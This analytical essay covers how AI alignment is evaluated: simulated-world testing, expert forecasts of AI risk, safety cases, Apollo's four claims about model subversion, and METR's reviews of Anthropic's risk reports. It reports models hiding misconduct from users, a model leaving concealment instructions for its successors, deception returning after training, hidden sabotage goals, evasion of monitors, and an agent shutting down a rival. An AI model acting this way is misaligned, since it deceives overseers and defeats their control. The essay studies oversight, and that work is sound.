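In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposed testing the process that produces a model, meaning the code developers write to train and align it. Developers would create many simulated worlds, each with its own inhabitants and synthetic training data. They would run the same process in every world, let the resulting model act there, and use a program to check whether it had failed, for instance whether it had taken control or somebody had used it to kill everyone.

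In a simulation, developers can let a disaster run its course. A model trained from the start only on data from the simulated world would also have no outside world to compare it with, so it might have more trouble recognising the simulation than a model trained on real text.

The guarantee comes from ordinary sampling in which each trial is a whole world. If 300 independently chosen worlds showed no failure, the rule of three would put the process's failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This holds for models of any capability, as long as the next world comes from the same distribution as the first 300.

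But the next world is the real one, which did not come from the developers' distribution. Kalai calls this a funny problem because the designers have to work backwards to a distribution from which reality would be a plausible sample. He thinks a broad range of worlds is more likely to expose a fault than one careful imitation of reality that might be wrong. That seems right, but the range could still leave out whatever matters most, and then the 1% bound would not apply to the real world.

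As with other clean records, the bound also holds only if the program recognises every failure and developers don't change the process. Each world requires its own training run, so 300 worlds would mean training 300 models, and even success in all of them would not rule out a 1% chance of catastrophe. Kalai acknowledged that this would be expensive and that the simulations might be too strict or too simple. He had no paper on the proposal at the time, but he based it loosely on one from 2021.

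Applied to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, the proposal replaces a theory of how minds change with a theory of which worlds resemble ours. Developers may find the second theory easier to examine, but they can't confirm it by running more simulations.

### What would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people on both sides of a related dispute to name the observations that would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven, mostly safety researchers and other specialists, were worried about AI. The other eleven were sceptics: two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

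The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

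Their views hardly moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, not to the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

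The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning observations that would shift their estimates, and the group made forecasts on the most promising. Nearly all were due to be settled by 2030. The table gives four of them, with each group's median forecasts. Before the participants considered any of these observations, the concerned group's median estimate was 25% and the sceptical group's was 0.1%.

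| Observation by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it does: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% |
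| A developer tries to disable its own AI system, which cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |

The first was expected to reduce disagreement between the groups the most. The concerned forecaster whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael and the sceptic they call Blake started 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR reported these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, leaving them about 30 points apart. If it did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of such a report, and expected the answer to remove about 5% of their disagreement.

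The gap is expected to narrow only because Yael and Blake made different predictions. Yael thought the report was 31.5% likely, and Blake thought it was 15% likely. If both had said 31.5%, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. An observation can bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is.

The last row of the table was the most divisive. The concerned participants trusted the named researchers, while most sceptics would ignore their change of mind. Both groups thought such a change unlikely, so the concerned were expected to become slightly more worried and the sceptics to keep their views. Ten participants said a year of more than 15% global economic growth by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful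 AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

The study's participants split over evidence in the same way as people in the dispute about capable systems. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what experts in general believe.

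The events of 2026 bear on two of the observations. The agents in the July incident did parts of what the METR question covers, such as taking over infrastructure. But Wijk and colleagues reconstructed only one attack and did not conclude that AI systems could replicate, support themselves and evade shutdown in the wild, so their investigation does not settle the question.

The question about disabling a system is much closer to a yes. OpenAI shut down its research model after the July attack, and a frontier research model probably cost more than $10 million. The answer therefore depends mainly on whether taking control to pass a test counts as seeking power and whether withdrawing a model counts as disabling it.

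The remaining two are still unresolved. No developer appears to have announced a 100-fold gain in efficiency within a month, and the named researchers have until 2030 to change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) notes that most of the answers will be known in 2030, but leaves open how much accuracy in forecasting 2030 should count as evidence about forecasts for 2100.

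The groups would still have disagreed even after a clear yes on the disabled system. By their own forecasts, the median sceptic would have moved from 0.1% to 0.2% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 30%.

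## Safety cases and outside review

A developer deciding whether to continue training a model, or whether to release it, may have test scores, audit reports, forecasts and monitoring records. These measure different things, so they can't be added up into one number. A safety case combines them in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic has noted that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally conclude with an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

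Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. Critics object that people arguing that a system is safe tend to notice only the evidence that it is. The usual remedy is to have someone else look for ways the argument could fail.

### How the parts fit together

The top claim might be that an AI agent can work on a company's code without doing serious damage. Two supporting subclaims might be that the agent seldom attempts anything harmful and that a monitor would stop most attempts in time. A deployment simulation could provide evidence for the first, and a detection rate measured on planted faults could provide evidence for the second.

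A defeater is a fact that would break one of these links. Some defeaters, such as a few dozen records of the agent deleting customers' files, show that a subclaim is false. Others only remove the support for a subclaim. For example, if the agent recognised the simulation as a test, its good conduct there is weak evidence of how it will behave at work, though it may still behave well. A developer should list both kinds before collecting the evidence, for the same reason that forecasters preregister their predictions.

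The strength of the case also depends on how the subclaims are combined. If the top claim needs all of them, the doubts add up. With 95% confidence in each of four subclaims, confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. If either of two subclaims would be enough, having both makes the case stronger, unless both could fail for the same reason, as two safeguards might.

### Four claims about subversion

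In November 2026, Apollo Research agreed to assess whether OpenAI's models engage in subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the alignment methods and controls meant for them or for later models. The newsletter writer thezvi, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the four claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026):

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
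3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo can test the first claim by comparing the rewards for training runs with and without subversive steps. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will provide relevant code and data, the results of reinforcement learning runs with their rewards and any available reasoning, and access to versions of the models saved partway through training. If subversive runs earned no more reward than honest ones, that would support the claim. The claim is already in some doubt because OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misconduct from users. If those instructions helped the model earn reward, the claim would be false.

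Even if the first claim is true, the model may still be subversive. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo gave a model safety training, then trained it further with rewards only for performance. The model's deceptive actions increased again. Training can therefore weaken a model's alignment even if no one has found a reward for subversion itself.

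A single confirmed case of subversion in a test would defeat the second claim. Clean results support it more strongly when the testers' detection rate is higher. In another of the joint experiments, researchers gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Alignment training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back, so testers without those prompts would have wrongly cleared the model. Evaluation awareness would also make clean results much weaker evidence.

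The third claim concerns a finite record of past activity, so it could in principle be confirmed by reading everything. In practice, monitors do the reading, and the claim is only as strong as their coverage and detection rate. If they review a million sessions, catch half of all attempts and find none, there could still have been up to about six attempts by the rule of three. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim, while a gap in the logs would weaken the evidence for it. Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, so a finding of no attempts would not apply to other models or earlier months.

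To support the fourth claim, researchers could plant subversive behavior in several models and measure how often a monitor that reads their reasoning detects it. They would also have to show that training never taught the models to keep suspicious thoughts out of that reasoning. The claim fails if a model can act on a goal without writing it down, or writes in a way that nobody can follow. OpenAI and Apollo have already found models consistently using odd terms in their reasoning that have no clear meaning to a reader.

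The four claims could easily fail together. If training penalised a model for writing down its plans, it might have taught the model to subvert its developers quietly. The first and fourth claims would then be false, but the tests and internal records could show no sign of subversion, so the second and third claims would seem well supported.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the fourth claim. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 50% likely to be subversive. If a subversive model's reasoning would be readable, the tests would expose it 70% of the time and the internal records 60% of the time, independently. If its reasoning would be unreadable, those figures fall to 10% and 5%. Clean results from both sources would then raise the evaluator's confidence that the model is not subversive to 89% in the readable case, but only to 54% in the unreadable one.

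An evaluator who thinks there is an 80% chance that the reasoning is readable ends up with 79% confidence. Any number of further tests that depend on readable reasoning could raise this only to about 85%, because they can't rule out that the reasoning is unreadable. Investigating whether the reasoning can be trusted would be more useful. OpenAI acknowledged that the results of its 2025 work with Apollo also depended on the researchers' ability to read and trust the models' reasoning.

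### Safety cases for training runs

A model can do damage well before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but developers usually plan to finish a safety case only by release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

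The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines recommend:

- **Alignment training:** developers should check training data with both AI agents and people, and avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task. They should keep a model's chain of thought hidden from automated graders. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
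- **Containment:** teams should use versions of the model in training to attack the isolated environment and every service the model could reach.
- **Monitoring:** developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and critical alerts should reach a person on call and pause the run automatically.

These are mostly practices and don't yet amount to an argument, since a developer could follow all of them and still not know how often a model would escape. The blocking threshold comes closest to what a safety case needs, because the developer decides beforehand that a certain result will stop the work. The tamper-proof transcripts would also help an assessor check a claim such as Apollo's third. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model by staff or customers.

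By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is least certain, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. Evidence of alignment therefore has to get stronger as the other protections become less restrictive.

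### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has published the fullest examples of such arguments, together with outside reviews. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Three general claims supported this conclusion: the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

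METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. It disputed part of the second claim, because a model might act on a simple misaligned goal without needing to write it down. Anthropic had also counted the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that they were unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a highly capable model might be just as easy to jailbreak, which would put the likelihood ratio close to 1.

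The review also changed the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR had given Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers.

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR was "uncertain" about one major claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. It knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought the model might have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial.

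The reviewers' other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Its main evidence was a small survey of its own staff, and it had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. Anthropic also never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would show that the model had dangerous goals, so readers can't tell which result would have changed the company's conclusion.

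METR was more confident in the overall conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are weak evidence on the claim METR was uncertain about, because a model hiding its goals could also go weeks without an incident.

Private answers to the reviewers' questions sometimes both raised and lowered their confidence. For example, Anthropic told METR that its own test of how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

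In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* says the change was based on behavior in extreme test conditions. In one experiment, several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims about misalignment. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Four subclaims support this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. The report also lists limitations that could undermine the argument. The evidence from earlier models would be weaker if models changed suddenly with scale, and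 the assessment would be weaker if models were more aware of being evaluated than Anthropic believes.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points to several of Anthropic's own disclosures. The company had exposed models' reasoning to pressure from graders, trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and left some agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. The first could defeat arguments that depend on readable reasoning, and the last leaves a gap in the record of what the agents did. Publishing such facts makes a safety case look weaker, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding them on their own.

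METR had much more evidence for its review of one part of the August report than for another. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. For the part on automated AI research, METR had extensive private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the acceleration of AI research.

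According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Readers could not check much of the evidence behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and other experts can't offer their own interpretations without seeing it.

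| METR's review | What the reviewers used | What Anthropic kept from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and interviews | Some technical details, and its answers to the checklist |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to over two dozen questions | Five passages, with little influence on METR's conclusions |
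| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report alone | Nothing in the review, though Anthropic could have vetoed it |
| Automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The deepest review was the hardest for readers to check. The public has to trust the reviewers' judgement of evidence it can't see, which is a reason to care who the reviewers are.

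### Rivals as reviewers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a kind of review that needed much less access. OpenAI reported that August that each company had run its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic's reason for comparing notes, as quoted by VentureBeat, was that no single team can explore every useful way of designing test scenarios.

In OpenAI's tests, Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models* also reports that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Which is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх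 моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic's tests raised concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and showed some sycophancy in most of the models except o3.

A company is unlikely to have prepared its model for a rival's private tests, so these results avoid one common source of false reassurance. But neither company examined the other's training, so the exercise could not support a claim like Apollo's first one. The companies may also miss the same problems, because their researchers read the same papers and use similar methods. The arrangement also depends on competitors' goodwill. That same month, Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use.

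### Reviewers inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can see things that a finished report leaves out. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort and on computers that never left the building. They found gaps that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions.

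OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not disclose those redactions on their own. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. The findings are therefore good evidence that the old system had gaps, but little evidence about whether the current one does.

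On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for a larger set of embedded assessments. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine the four claims about subversion. METR will check OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and that Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

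Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the new terms far more limited. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

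OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, was not persuaded. He had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and he thinks embedded auditing will fail if companies hire auditors only for a specific job.

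How much the restrictions matter depends on the claim. Apollo needs rewards and transcripts far more than it needs Slack to find out whether training rewarded subversion. But if the claim is about whether a model has attempted subversion during internal use, an employee's remark about a strange result might be the only trace of a case that every monitor missed. Employees who know something awkward may also be the least willing to say it while the company is listening.

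### Redaction, payment and the choice of question

Apollo's terms for publication are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

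The right to disclose redactions and refusals matters because a secret veto biases the published reviews. Suppose reviewers write ten reports, six favourable and four critical, and companies block two of the critical ones. Readers then see six favourable reports out of eight, or 75% instead of 60%. If they know that companies blocked two reports, they can allow for it. A veto can also make the published reports less critical, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid being blocked.

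Payment can create the same pressure. A reviewer who depends on a company for fees, or for an invitation to the next assessment, has a reason not to embarrass it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may be the quickest way to improve a training run, but the public should give less weight to a favourable report from a contractor than to one from a reviewer who doesn't depend on the company. A regulator or a fund supported by the whole industry could pay reviewers instead, which would make them less dependent on any one company.

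A company can also influence a review by choosing the question, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face inquiry. Apollo's four claims concern subversion, so they would not cover a model that does harm by following a user's bad instructions. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run, but OpenAI chose the run. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies, including their most capable internal models. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at regular intervals instead of before releases, which gives a company less control over when outsiders look and which model they see.

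### Whether companies act on the findings

A review can be independent and correct without making anything safer. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It identified 179 findings of significant risk in named models or developers. For 154 of these (86%), it found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate response, such as adding a safeguard or changing the model, and crediting the finding for it.

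Governments did little more. The researchers could trace some effect on policy to 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those effects involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate how often companies did nothing, because a company might fix a flaw quietly or without crediting whoever found it. Outsiders can't tell by how much, since they can't distinguish a quiet repair from no repair. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as drugs, transport and finance, and recommend formal rules for how companies respond to findings and how somebody verifies the repairs. Under such rules, METR and Redwood could have returned to OpenAI after the patches and retried the same attacks.
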